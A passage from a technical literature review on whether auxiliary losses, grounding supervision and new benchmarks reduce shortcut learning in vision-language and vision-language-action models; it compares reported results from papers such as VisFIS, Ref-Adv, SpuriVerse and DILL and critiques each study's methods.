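Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2019), in *Weak Supervision helps Emergence of Word-Object Alignment and improves Vision-Language Tasks*, added an alignment loss to a transformer much like LXMERT. For each word, an extra head predicts which of the 36 detected objects the word refers to. It compares the word's vector $s_i$ with each object's vector $o_j$, keeps the three best matches and turns them into probabilities:

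$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{s_i\cdot o_j}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The target $A^*$ spreads its probability over several detected objects. Half of each object's weight depends on how much its box overlaps with the annotated one, and half on how close its predicted label is in meaning to the word. For the word "fork", a correctly placed box labelled "plate" therefore gets less weight than one labelled "fork". The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $A^*$ and $A$, which measures how far the predicted probabilities $A$ are from the target.

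The training data were compiled the same way as LXMERT's, and about 6 million of the image-sentence pairs had word-region links from GQA and Visual Genome. The loss raised GQA accuracy from 54.9 to 60.5 per cent. Consistency, GQA's measure of whether a model's answers to related questions agree, rose from 79.5 to 89.7 per cent.

The alignment loss's gain on GQA may be smaller than it looks, because neither the model trained with the loss nor the one trained without it was fine-tuned on GQA after the joint pretraining. The loss may have taught the model much of what fine-tuning would have taught it. LXMERT, which has no alignment loss, scored 60.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. On NLVR2, where Kervadec and colleagues fine-tuned both versions, the loss raised accuracy by only one point, from 74.5 to 75.5 per cent. The gain was about the same on a subset balanced against visual biases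 (1.4 points) as on the unbalanced one (1.2 points), which they take as evidence that the gain has nothing to do with bias. A method that weakened a shortcut should help more on the balanced subset, but the two gains are too close to show whether this one did.

Kervadec and colleagues also claim that alignment doesn't necessarily emerge from the task losses alone. Their evidence is attention maps from one of the layers in which image and text exchange information. Nearly all the words attended to the same objects until the alignment loss was added to training, after which words attended most to the objects they name. But the maps cover only a few examples and a single layer, and the researchers acknowledge that a network could align words and objects elsewhere.

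Other work suggests that grounding can also improve without region labels. Khan, Kuehne and colleagues (2021), in *Found a Reason for me?*, trained models on question answering alone and improved their grounding by adding a module that uses the question to select visual features.

A model can also do well on a task without grounding every noun. Rajabi and Košecká (2023), in *Towards Grounded Visual Spatial Reasoning in Multi-Modal Vision Language Models*, fine-tuned LXMERT to judge whether captions such as "The bed is next to the bicycle" match an image. It judged 65.7 per cent of captions about unfamiliar objects correctly. The object detector had labelled both objects in the caption in only 30 per cent of these correct judgements, even counting synonyms, and neither object in 14 per cent. Some of these successes are luck, since guessing would get half of the captions right, and the detector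 may have found an object but given it another name. Still, a correct judgement is weak evidence that the model has located the objects in the caption.

Another problem is that a model can link words to the right regions and still use the word-order shortcut. For example, it can link "pastry" to the pastry and "fork" to the fork, but pick the pastry when given the phrase "the blue fork next to the pastry". The alignment loss rewards both links, whatever the order of the words. It might help the model represent the two objects separately, but it doesn't directly teach the model which of them the phrase describes.

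### Predicting positions and depth

Spatial relations are closer to what Ref-Adv tests. Banerjee, Gokhale and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Relative Spatial Reasoning for Visual Question Answering*, trained LXMERT to predict where objects are in three dimensions while it learned to answer GQA questions. The horizontal and vertical coordinates of an object came from the centre of its box, and its depth came from a separate network that estimates depth from a single photograph. For each pair of objects, the model predicts the vector

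$$(x_1-x_2,\; y_1-y_2,\; z_1-z_2).$$

The best version sorts each component into one of 15 ranges, which are narrower for short distances, rather than predicting exact numbers. The total loss weights the answers at 0.7 and the positions at 0.3.

GQA test accuracy rose from 60.34 to 62.11 per cent. However, the best model also received extra inputs: features from patches of the image, and the distance vectors themselves. It was therefore partly reconstructing information that it already had. The validation results show how much depended on these inputs:

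| LXMERT trained to predict positions | Positions in the right range | GQA validation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra inputs | 52.8% | 60.05% |
| With image patches | 71.7% | 60.64% |
| With distance vectors | 74.2% | 61.32% |
| With both | 81.5% | 62.32% |

The extra inputs added 2.3 points to GQA accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues don't report a model that has the inputs but no position loss, so it is unclear how much the loss contributed. Accuracy varied with the prediction target. Models that predicted the distances between objects scored 59.5 to 62.3 per cent on the validation questions, depending on the version, compared with a baseline of 59.4. Models that predicted the centre of each object scored 57.3 to 59.9 per cent, and three of the four versions fell below the baseline.

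The best model's answers were also more consistent with its position predictions. For 18 per cent of the questions that the plain model answered correctly, the output of its position head was inconsistent with the answer, for instance placing an object on the right when the answer was "left". The figure for the best model was 3 per cent. But that model received the distances as input, which makes its position head more accurate whether or not its answers depend on the same information.

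On GQA-OOD, accuracy rose from 49.8 to 50.3 per cent for rare answers and from 57.7 to 59.4 per cent for common ones, so the gap between them widened from 7.9 to 9.1 points, much as it did with program prediction. The gain on rare answers is too small to mean much on this test set. These results give little support to Banerjee and colleagues' suggestion that the position task might make the model rely less on spurious correlations in language.

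In *Probing the Role of Positional Information in Vision-Language Models*, Rösch and Libovický (2023) tested more directly whether better spatial skills carry over to question answering. They first found that an ordinary LXMERT rejected nearly all captions from other images but almost never rejected a caption in which they had replaced a position word with its opposite, such as "background" with "foreground".

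They then pretrained LXMERT again with two additions. One was a head that predicts nine relations for every pair of objects, such as whether one is to the left of the other. The other was a change to image-text matching: half of the captions with a position word now had the opposite word, and the model had to reject them. The table compares the versions that receive the corners of each box, as LXMERT normally does:

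| Test | Ordinary LXMERT | With position training |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects predicted correctly | 88.7% | 92.1% |
| Captions with the opposite position word rejected | 1.7% | 79.3% |
| GQA accuracy | 59.0% | 58.7% |
| GQA questions with words such as "left" | 66.2% | 67.6% |
| GQA questions with words such as "behind" | 49.4% | 48.3% |

The model became far better at the auxiliary tasks, but its GQA accuracy didn't improve. On the 2,050 questions with words such as "left", its accuracy rose by 1.4 points, or about one standard error. The caption test may also overstate the model's ability, because every caption in it was false. A model that had only become more likely to reject captions with position words would also score higher.

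Rösch and Libovický offer several explanations. Few of the pretraining captions contain position words, the object detector is weak, and they may have given the position loss too much weight. GQA is also an imprecise test of spatial understanding. According to *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023), over 92 per cent of its validation questions combine several kinds of reasoning, so a failure to recognise an object can hide an improvement in spatial understanding.

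The position task also has a shortcut. When LXMERT received no coordinates, its features still predicted 80.0 per cent of the relations correctly before position training and 88.2 per cent after it. This is probably because the type of object indicates its usual place. Shoes, for example, tend to be at the bottom of a photograph and the sky at the top. An auxiliary task that the model can largely solve from the names of objects does less to make the trunk encode where things are in a particular image.

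Newer models show more transfer, at least to other spatial questions. *DepthEvidence* (2026) adds a geometry module to the vision-language model Qwen3.5-4B. When the model was trained with the module and only the ordinary answer loss, its accuracy on questions about relative geometry stayed at 58.4 per cent. Adding three more losses raised it to 62.7 per cent, so the gain came from the losses rather than the module alone. The full method also improved all four spatial scores on a wider set of benchmarks, while other scores changed only modestly. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) also reports strong results on spatial relations and relative depth after training that improved a model's internal geometry. These results show that spatial losses can teach a useful skill, but they don't measure whether the models stopped using a shortcut.

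### Training answers to depend on the right regions

A model may know where the fork is and still ignore it when it answers. An auxiliary head can't prevent this, because it changes only the trunk. Two methods from 2019, HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR), act on the answer itself. Both measure how sensitive the probability of an answer $a$ is to the features $v_i$ of each region:

$$S(a,v_i)=\sum_k \frac{\partial P(a\mid \text{image},\text{question})}{\partial v_{i,k}}.$$

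HINT ranks the regions by this sensitivity for the correct answer and penalises the model when the ranking differs from one based on people's judgements. To collect these judgements, an experiment had people answer questions about blurred images and sharpen the parts they needed to see. The judgements cover only 9 per cent of the VQA-CP questions.

SCR needs only a division of the regions into important and unimportant ones, which can come from written explanations of the answers. It penalises the model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. It also penalises the model if the region that most affects the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more.

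Both methods seemed to work well on VQA-CP v2. HINT's published score was 46.7 per cent and SCR's was 49.5, while BUTD, the model they started from, scores about 40.

### Random regions worked as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both methods and then changed the regions. In one version they inverted people's importance scores, so the model learned to depend on irrelevant parts of the image. In two others they used random scores, fixed in one and changed with every pass through the data in the other. The table gives average accuracy on the VQA-CP test over five runs. "Other" questions are those not answered with yes, no or a number.

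| Regions used in training | HINT, all | SCR, all | HINT, yes/no | SCR, yes/no | HINT, other | SCR, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain BUTD) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 67.2 | 73.4 | 47.1 | 46.4 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 66.9 | 74.7 | 46.9 | 45.1 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 67.1 | 74.7 | 46.9 | 45.1 |

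The choice of regions made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Differences between the versions of each method weren't statistically significant, and the versions got the same questions right or wrong at least about 90 per cent of the time.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gains come from regularisation, which makes the model rely less on how common each answer was in training. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0 per cent to 73.9 with HINT and 75.9 with SCR. On the standard VQA dataset, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, both methods lowered validation accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent. A model that had learned to use the right parts of the image should have improved on both datasets.

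To test this explanation, they replaced the region losses with a penalty that uses no information about the image. If $p$ is the model's vector of answer scores, $y$ the correct scores and BCE the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{BCE}(p,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p,0).$$

The second term pushes every score towards zero, including that of the correct answer. If an answer's target score is 1, the total loss is lowest when the model gives it a score of $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is one half when $\lambda=1$. The penalty therefore discourages all confident answers. Applying it to a fixed 1 per cent of the questions raised VQA-CP accuracy to 48.9 per cent, about as much as HINT and SCR did, and lowered accuracy on the standard dataset by less.

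The results by question type support this conclusion and link it to the flaws of VQA-CP. Nearly all of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where the common answer in training is rare in the test set, so a model can gain many points just by answering "no" less often. On "other" questions, which are harder to get right by a trick, HINT and SCR gained less than a point over plain BUTD.

Training on relevant regions may still have had a small effect. On the "other" questions, SCR scored 2.9 points higher with relevant regions than with random ones. Models trained on relevant regions also had the best grounding, although it remained poor. The most influential region was one of the three most relevant for only 30 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 20 per cent of SCR's.

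These experiments show that a higher score on shifted data isn't enough to establish that grounding is the cause. They don't directly refute the case for the alignment loss, because they all used BUTD, which isn't a transformer, and applied the region losses after the model had learned the task. The alignment loss trains a separate head throughout pretraining, using word-region links for millions of sentences.

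### Later tests, including transformers

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied with a method that passes the random-region test. VisFIS adds four objectives to the ordinary answer loss:

- The model should answer correctly when it receives only the important regions.
- It should be uncertain when it receives only the unimportant ones.
- Its answer should have little sensitivity to the unimportant regions.
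- The importance it gives to each region should resemble the importance that people give it.

VisFIS was tested on three datasets, each with an ordinary and a shifted test set. The largest gain came on CLEVR-XAI, a set of questions about artificial images in which the relevant objects are known exactly. The BUTD model's accuracy on shifted data rose from 36.8 to 43.8 per cent with the correct regions and fell to 33.3 per cent with random ones. On GQA, it rose from 31.8 to 34.9 per cent with the correct regions and fell to 29.9 per cent with random ones. Because the gains depended on correct region labels, general regularisation can't explain them. In the same experiments, existing methods, including HINT and SCR, mostly failed to improve on baselines trained without region labels.

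The gap between BUTD's accuracy on ordinary and shifted test sets gives some indication of whether VisFIS made it less dependent on shortcuts. On CLEVR-XAI, the gap shrank from 34.6 to 29.0 points with VisFIS. On GQA, it stayed at about 20 points because accuracy rose by three points on both test sets.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier tests gave region losses little chance to work. In their GQA data, the detector correctly identified all the relevant objects for only 30 per cent of the training questions. The usual procedure also marks a detected object as relevant if its box overlaps enough with the right place, even if the detector has mislabelled it. On average it marked 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 of them had the right name and attributes.

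With uncorrected training inputs, VisFIS raised BUTD's accuracy under distribution shift by 0.9 points. The gain was 3.3 points when missing objects were added to the training inputs and wrong labels were fixed. The test inputs were left as the detector produced them.

Both studies also tested LXMERT, though Reich and Schultz used a much smaller version. The table gives accuracy on ordinary and shifted data, in that order:

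| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA, detector's inputs | GQA, corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 86.9 / 73.8 | 67.8 / 51.8 | 65.0 / 52.7 |
| HINT | 87.0 / 74.6 | 64.4 / 48.6 | 63.3 / 51.0 |
| SCR | 86.7 / 74.0 | 67.8 / 51.9 | 65.0 / 52.8 |
| VisFIS | 87.4 / 74.8 | 64.2 / 47.4 | 64.1 / 53.3 |
| VisFIS, random regions | 85.8 / 71.8 | – | – |

On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS raised accuracy on shifted test data by 1.1 points for LXMERT and 7.0 points for BUTD. On GQA, it lowered LXMERT's accuracy on shifted data by 4.4 points when the model used the detector's inputs. With corrected inputs, it raised that accuracy by 0.6 points overall and by 2.8 points on the test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. HINT lowered accuracy on GQA with both kinds of input, and SCR had almost no effect.

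There is some evidence that region losses can help a transformer when the labels are accurate, but the benefit is small. Correcting the inputs without any region loss already raised LXMERT's shifted accuracy by 0.9 points, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary data by 2.9 points. It also requires knowing which objects matter for each training question, which is rarely possible outside datasets such as GQA. When Reich and Schultz tried the same approach with BUTD on questions written by people, they found no consistent benefit.

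### Separating grounding from regularisation

The simplest control is to keep the auxiliary loss but replace its targets with random ones or with those of another example. If accuracy on shifted data still rises, the content of the labels isn't the cause. HINT and SCR failed this test, while VisFIS and program prediction passed it. The studies of word-object alignment and position prediction don't report this control. For the alignment loss, it would require retraining the model with each word linked to a random object in the same image.

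Comparison with random targets can also overstate the benefit of correct regions, because a model can learn random targets only by memorising them. VisFIS with random regions also hides objects that the model needs to answer, so accuracy can be expected to fall. The benefit of correct regions is therefore best measured against the plain model. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS improves BUTD's accuracy on shifted data by 7.0 points over the plain model, but by 10.5 points over the version with random regions.

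An unrelated auxiliary task avoids this problem if the model can learn it. For example, the extra head could predict the average brightness of each region, which is visible in the image but irrelevant to most questions. If this helped as much as matching words to objects, the benefit would probably come from sharing the trunk with a second task, whatever that task was. Akula and colleagues' comparison of GQA-Rel with ordinary VQA questions follows the same logic, although VQA is related to referring expressions.

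Researchers need to check whether grounding itself improved. Maps of attention or sensitivity aren't enough, because they may not reflect what the answer depends on. Ying and colleagues therefore removed the regions that a map marked as important and measured whether the model's confidence in its answer fell. When a map passed such checks, the answer was right about 90 per cent of the time if the map also matched people's judgements, but only about 12.5 per cent of the time if it differed strongly from them. For maps that did badly on the checks, agreement with people was almost unrelated to accuracy.

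Even a good measure of grounding can't replace a test on shifted data. In Reich and Schultz's experiment with human-written questions, VisFIS with corrected inputs raised the share of well-grounded questions in the shifted test from 8.4 to 18.7 per cent, but accuracy on the same questions stayed at 28.6 per cent. Ying and colleagues also found, across many versions of BUTD, that ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with shifted accuracy, and that adding their measures of whether a model used the right regions didn't improve the prediction.

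## Do today's models, trained on many tasks, still take shortcuts?

Training on twelve datasets was unusual when Lu and colleagues did it for 12-in-1 in 2019. Developers now train most vision-language models on large mixtures of tasks, such as describing images, answering questions, reading text and locating objects. The models usually produce every answer as text, including the coordinates of bounding boxes, so the tasks share even the output layer. Two benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these models still take shortcuts, which would mean that training on many tasks is not enough to prevent them.

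The benchmarks can't isolate the effect of training on many tasks, because current models also have far more parameters and training data than ViLBERT. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluated 194 vision-language models from 16 families and found that the size and curation of the training data were among the more reliable predictors of robustness to misleading correlations. So a current model may avoid a shortcut because of its training data rather than the number of tasks it was trained on.

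### Telling similar objects apart

A model can often find the right object in RefCOCOg without using the whole phrase, because the image contains few other objects of the same type. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark, which shares its name with the 2020 test set but has different images and phrases. It has 5,000 phrases about 2,833 images. Every image has at least three objects of the target's type, including a "hard distractor" that fits only part of the phrase. In a picture of several mugs, two of them red, the phrase might be "the red mug that isn't on a saucer".

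GPT-4o wrote many of the phrases, and people wrote the rest. GPT-4o worked in two steps. It first picked the two most similar objects and listed what distinguished them from the others and from each other. It then combined just enough of these details to identify the target. When Dong and colleagues asked for a whole phrase in one step, GPT-4o tended to add redundant details, which make shortcuts possible. Three annotators had to agree that a phrase was correct and unambiguous and that the image contained a hard distractor. Only 18.7 per cent of the machine-written phrases passed.

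Dong and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of Gemini 2.5, and several sizes of InternVL-3 and Qwen2.5-VL. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.7 per cent when it reasoned step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1 per cent, and the largest InternVL-3 scored 58.4. GPT-4o had an advantage, however, because it chose among numbered objects marked by a separate program, while most of the other models had to give coordinates.

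For two of the models, Dong and colleagues also changed the phrases, on both the new benchmark and the older ones:

| Phrase given to the model | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, RefCOCOg | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Ref-Adv (2026) | InternVL-3-14B, RefCOCOg | InternVL-3-14B, Ref-Adv (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.9 | 58.3 | 88.5 | 52.3 |
| One detail removed | 85.3 | 51.9 | 83.8 | 45.2 |
| Words shuffled | 75.3 | 41.5 | 74.9 | 38.6 |
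| "The one" | 38.3 | 21.4 | 38.2 | 22.8 |

On the original phrases, both models score more than 30 points lower on the 2026 Ref-Adv than on RefCOCOg, and the gap from their RefCOCO scores of about 92 per cent is slightly larger. Shortcuts probably explain only part of these gaps, since Ref-Adv also has smaller objects, longer phrases and more objects that could be confused with the target.

Dong and colleagues take the larger drops after shuffling as evidence that the new benchmark requires more understanding of the text. The drops in points are weak evidence for this, since InternVL-3 loses 13.7 points on the 2026 Ref-Adv and 13.6 on RefCOCOg. But the models also have less accuracy to lose on the new benchmark. The bottom row gives their accuracy when the phrase contains no information about the target, so the difference between the top and bottom rows is what they gain from the phrase.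 By this measure, word order matters more on the new benchmark, because shuffling removes about 46 per cent of that gain on the 2026 Ref-Adv and about 28 per cent on RefCOCOg, for both models.

The drops on RefCOCOg are also close to the 12.2 points that ViLBERT lost in 2020. This is probably because of the dataset, since people can understand about 84 per cent of its phrases with the words in any order.

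Removing a detail should have lowered the score much more. If every phrase contained only the details needed to identify its target, removing one would make the phrase fit at least two objects, and even a perfect model would be right only about half the time. Qwen2.5-VL still scored 51.9 per cent, only 6.4 points less than with the full phrase. Either many phrases still identify the target without the missing detail, or the model wasn't using most of the details. Testing people on the shortened phrases would help decide between these explanations.

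### Newer scores

Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ReferFlow*, report scores for newer models alongside their own system, ReferFlow:

| Model | Parameters | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv (2026) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 84.9 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| Youtu-VL | 4 billion | 92.6 | 48.5 | 44.1 |
| WeDetect-Ref | 2 billion | 92.1 | 52.5 | 39.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 38 billion | 89.8 | 57.6 | 32.2 |
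| Qwen3.5 | 4 billion | 88.4 | 59.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 90.6 | 66.7 | 23.9 |
| ReferFlow | 2 billion | 92.9 | 67.7 | 25.2 |

Scores on the 2026 Ref-Adv benchmark have risen, but a model's RefCOCOg score is still a poor predictor of its Ref-Adv score. Youtu-VL beats the smaller Qwen3.5 by 4 points on RefCOCOg but trails it by 11 points on Ref-Adv.

Among the largest models, size makes little difference. On Ref-Adv-s, a public subset of 1,142 phrases, Dong and colleagues report that Qwen3.5 scores 67.3 per cent with 27 billion parameters and 68.0 per cent with 397 billion. Training a model to reason at length has a larger effect. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained this way scores 59.5 per cent, while the ordinary version scores 47.2 per cent, or 52.3 per cent when prompted to think first.

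Combining models helps a little. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, ran three models from different developers and kept the region most of them chose, which gave 69.8 per cent on Ref-Adv-s. For about 22 per cent of the phrases, none of the three found the target. The models may share a shortcut on these phrases, or the objects may be hard to see. Negation doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, because the best of the three did better on phrases with a negation than on those without. Neither of these newer comparisons includes the leading proprietary models, which may do better.

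Models' responses to phrases that describe nothing in the image are a clearer sign of a shortcut. In *RefBench-PRO*, by Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), 1,000 of the 6,000 phrases are of this kind, and the model should decline to give a box. Qwen3-VL-8B found the right object for 71.4 per cent of the other phrases but declined for only 15.8 per cent of the phrases with no target. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined for 3.1 per cent. In datasets such as RefCOCOg, every phrase has a target, so returning a box is always right. A model trained mainly on such data has no minority examples from which to learn to decline.

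### 124 misleading cues

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in question answering without deciding in advance what they would be. One example is a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine, which may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, from the errors of GPT-4o:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
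2. GPT-4o then examined these errors and attributed 1,717 of them to a misleading cue. People agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all of them.
4. Yang and colleagues kept a case if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse on the pictures with the cue.

This left 124 patterns, each with one real photograph and ten generated pictures that contain the cue. The last step is a fairly loose filter. If the cue had no effect, a model that was right half the time would still show a gap of 30 points or more about 13 per cent of the time, because there are only ten pictures of each kind. At least one of three independent models would do so about a third of the time. Some of the 124 patterns may therefore not be shortcuts, although people had already judged all of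 them plausible.

All 15 models tested scored between 15.3 and 37.9 per cent on the real photographs, below the 40.7 per cent for random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, they scored between 64.0 and 85.5 per cent.

GPT-4o's score of 15.3 per cent means little, because the photographs came from its own errors. Models that make similar errors are also at a disadvantage. The generated pictures are a fairer test, especially for models that weren't used in the filtering. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0 per cent on them and 85.5 on ordinary questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37.4 and 78.8. Some of this difference may arise because the questions about the generated pictures are harder even without the cue. Scores on the pictures without the cue would show how much, but Yang and colleagues used those pictures only to select the patterns. All the models date from 2025 or earlier,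 so these results may not apply to the newest ones.

Both models improved more when the prompt warned them of misleading features and asked them to list those features before answering than when it only asked them to reason step by step. GPT-4o's score on the photographs rose from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent with the warning prompt, and to 25.0 per cent with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 37.9 to 51.6 per cent with the warning prompt and did not change with step-by-step prompting.

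### Does learning to avoid some shortcuts help with others?

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the patterns and tested them on the rest. No pattern appeared in both training and testing. In the table, "misleading" is accuracy on real photographs with unseen cues:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B, misleading | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary |
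|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Real photographs with cues | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on unseen cues. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions had little effect, so additional training alone doesn't explain the gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking past the most obvious cue.

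Another possibility resembles the flaw in VQA-CP. In every misleading training example, the answer the cue suggests is wrong. A model could therefore improve by learning to avoid the most obvious answer, much as BUTD's score rose when Teney and colleagues discarded its first choice. This would also explain why accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, fell by 14 points for Qwen2.5-VL and almost 17 for Llama. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching pictures without the cue would help settle this, because a model that had learned to ignore cues should still do well on them.

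The mixed training data give better evidence of a real skill, because the ordinary questions penalise a model for always rejecting the obvious answer. Both models still gained 29.6 points on unseen cues and lost only 7 to 9 points on ordinary questions. At these rates, total accuracy would rise only if misleading questions made up more than about a fifth of all questions. In the original benchmarks, people confirmed a misleading cue in only 0.35 per cent of questions. The true share must be higher, since the search covered only GPT-4o's errors, but it is probably well below a fifth.

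These experiments use minority examples directly instead of adding a second task. They support the sentence-pair experiments' conclusion that such examples matter a great deal. They also suggest that what a model learns from one shortcut can carry over to others.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also trains on examples chosen to expose a shortcut, in this case the link between an object and its usual background. Its loss has two parts:

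$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} .$$

In one version, the first part preserves the model's correct answers on images that show the object without its usual background. The second part lowers the model's confidence that the object is present when an image shows only the background. This reduced errors caused by backgrounds in several models, including Qwen3.5-9B, and mostly preserved general performance. The formula resembles the one for multi-task learning, but both parts act on the same answer, so the model can't satisfy the second part while still answering from the background. However, someone has to identify the misleading background first.

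### Auxiliary losses in current models

A model that produces text normally receives a loss only on its words. Nothing directly requires the language model to preserve visual details that the words don't need. *Perceiving Beyond Language Priors* (2025) adds a loss for this purpose. A second vision encoder, I-JEPA, computes features of the image, and the language model's outputs at the image positions have to match them:

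$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next word}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}} ,$$

where the second term is the mean squared error between the two sets of features.

A loss like this could make the trunk keep information that a shortcut doesn't use. But it rewards keeping everything that I-JEPA's features describe, including backgrounds. In Hu and colleagues' example of cows and pastures, keeping the background might make the shortcut easier to use.

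ReferFlow uses a more selective version. It breaks a complicated phrase into steps and represents each object along the way with two internal vectors. During training, an extra decoder has to reconstruct the object's visual features and bounding box from these vectors. Adding this task raised the model's score from 88.5 to 90.5 per cent on RefCOCOg, and from 32.8 to 37.4 per cent on GroundingME, a harder benchmark that tests fine-grained visual understanding.

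The gain in points is larger on GroundingME, the harder benchmark, but the task removed only 7 per cent of the errors there, compared with 17 per cent on RefCOCOg. This looks more like a general improvement than a shift away from shortcuts. The task helped more when a phrase needed many steps. The share of steps the model got right rose from 40.8 to 48.9 per cent for sequences of six or more steps, but only from 59.6 to 61.8 per cent for sequences of two. The reconstructed features therefore seem to help the model remember earlier objects.

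Gao and colleagues didn't include the 2026 benchmark Ref-Adv in this comparison. The complete system scores 25 points higher on Ref-Adv than Qwen3-VL-2B, the model it is built on. But it was also trained on 1.6 million additional examples and went through a stage of reinforcement learning, so the reconstruction task may account for little of the difference.

### A robot that mistakes the camera angle for the task

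The most tightly controlled recent test of an auxiliary objective comes from robotics. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs robot arm movements. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on data with a deliberate shortcut. They divided ten simulated tasks into two groups of five. During training, the model saw one group only from the left and the other only from the right, so the camera angle revealed which group a task belonged to. They then swapped the angles for the test.

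A model that follows the instruction should still perform the right task, but one that relies on the camera angle will perform a task from the group that was paired with that angle in training. Kim and colleagues measured the success rate and the "shortcut degree", which is how often the model makes this mistake.

Their method, DILL, first trains two video encoders on other robot recordings. One learns to represent the task and the other the "domain", which covers the camera angle, lighting, background and image quality. For the task encoder, a pair consists of the same clip shown in two different ways, for instance from two angles. For the domain encoder, it consists of two different clips altered in the same way. Both encoders minimise

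$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k^{+})/\tau\big)},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i^{+}$ are the vectors for the two members of a pair, sim is their cosine similarity, $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when each vector is closer to its partner than to the partners of the others. To match its pairs, the task encoder has to ignore the camera angle. A further loss discourages the task and domain vectors from carrying the same information.

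The robot model, built on Qwen2.5-VL, then learns three things at once, with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ on their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{movement}}+b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{future}}+c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}} .$$

The first loss trains the network to copy the demonstrated movements. The second trains it to predict the task vector of the next few frames. The third discourages domain information in its representation of the current image. The action head, which chooses the movements, receives only the predicted vector and this representation. The robot doesn't need the two encoders after training.

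Kim and colleagues compared DILL with five other versions of the model:

| Version | Training angles | Unseen middle angle | Swapped angles | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies movements only | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| The same, with the extra recordings | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| Also predicts ordinary features of future frames | 76% | 24% | 0% | 65% |
| Predicts future task vectors instead | 60% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
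| Separates out domain information, no future prediction | 50% | 62% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

The plain model never completed the right task after the swap, and in 73 per cent of trials it performed a task from the other group. DILL had a success rate of 0.58 and a shortcut degree of 0.05.

The third and fourth versions have the same architecture and extra recordings but differ in what they predict. Predicting ordinary features of future frames left the shortcut almost intact, probably because those features also depend on the camera angle. Predicting task vectors nearly eliminated it. So the choice of target mattered, and predicting the future did not help by itself. The fifth version doesn't predict the future, yet it resisted the shortcut slightly better than DILL did. However, it succeeded only half the time on the original angles.

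A test with a real robot arm gave similar results. In training, instructions about red objects always came with the left view and those about blue objects with the right view. When the views were swapped, the plain model succeeded in 29.7 per cent of trials and chose the wrong colour in 47.2 per cent. DILL succeeded in 80.2 per cent and never chose the wrong colour. A version trained to predict the current task vector instead of the future one did as well (83.3 per cent, also with no wrong colours). Predicting the future vector helped more in other tasks, raising success by about five percentage points when the lighting, background or viewpoint changed.

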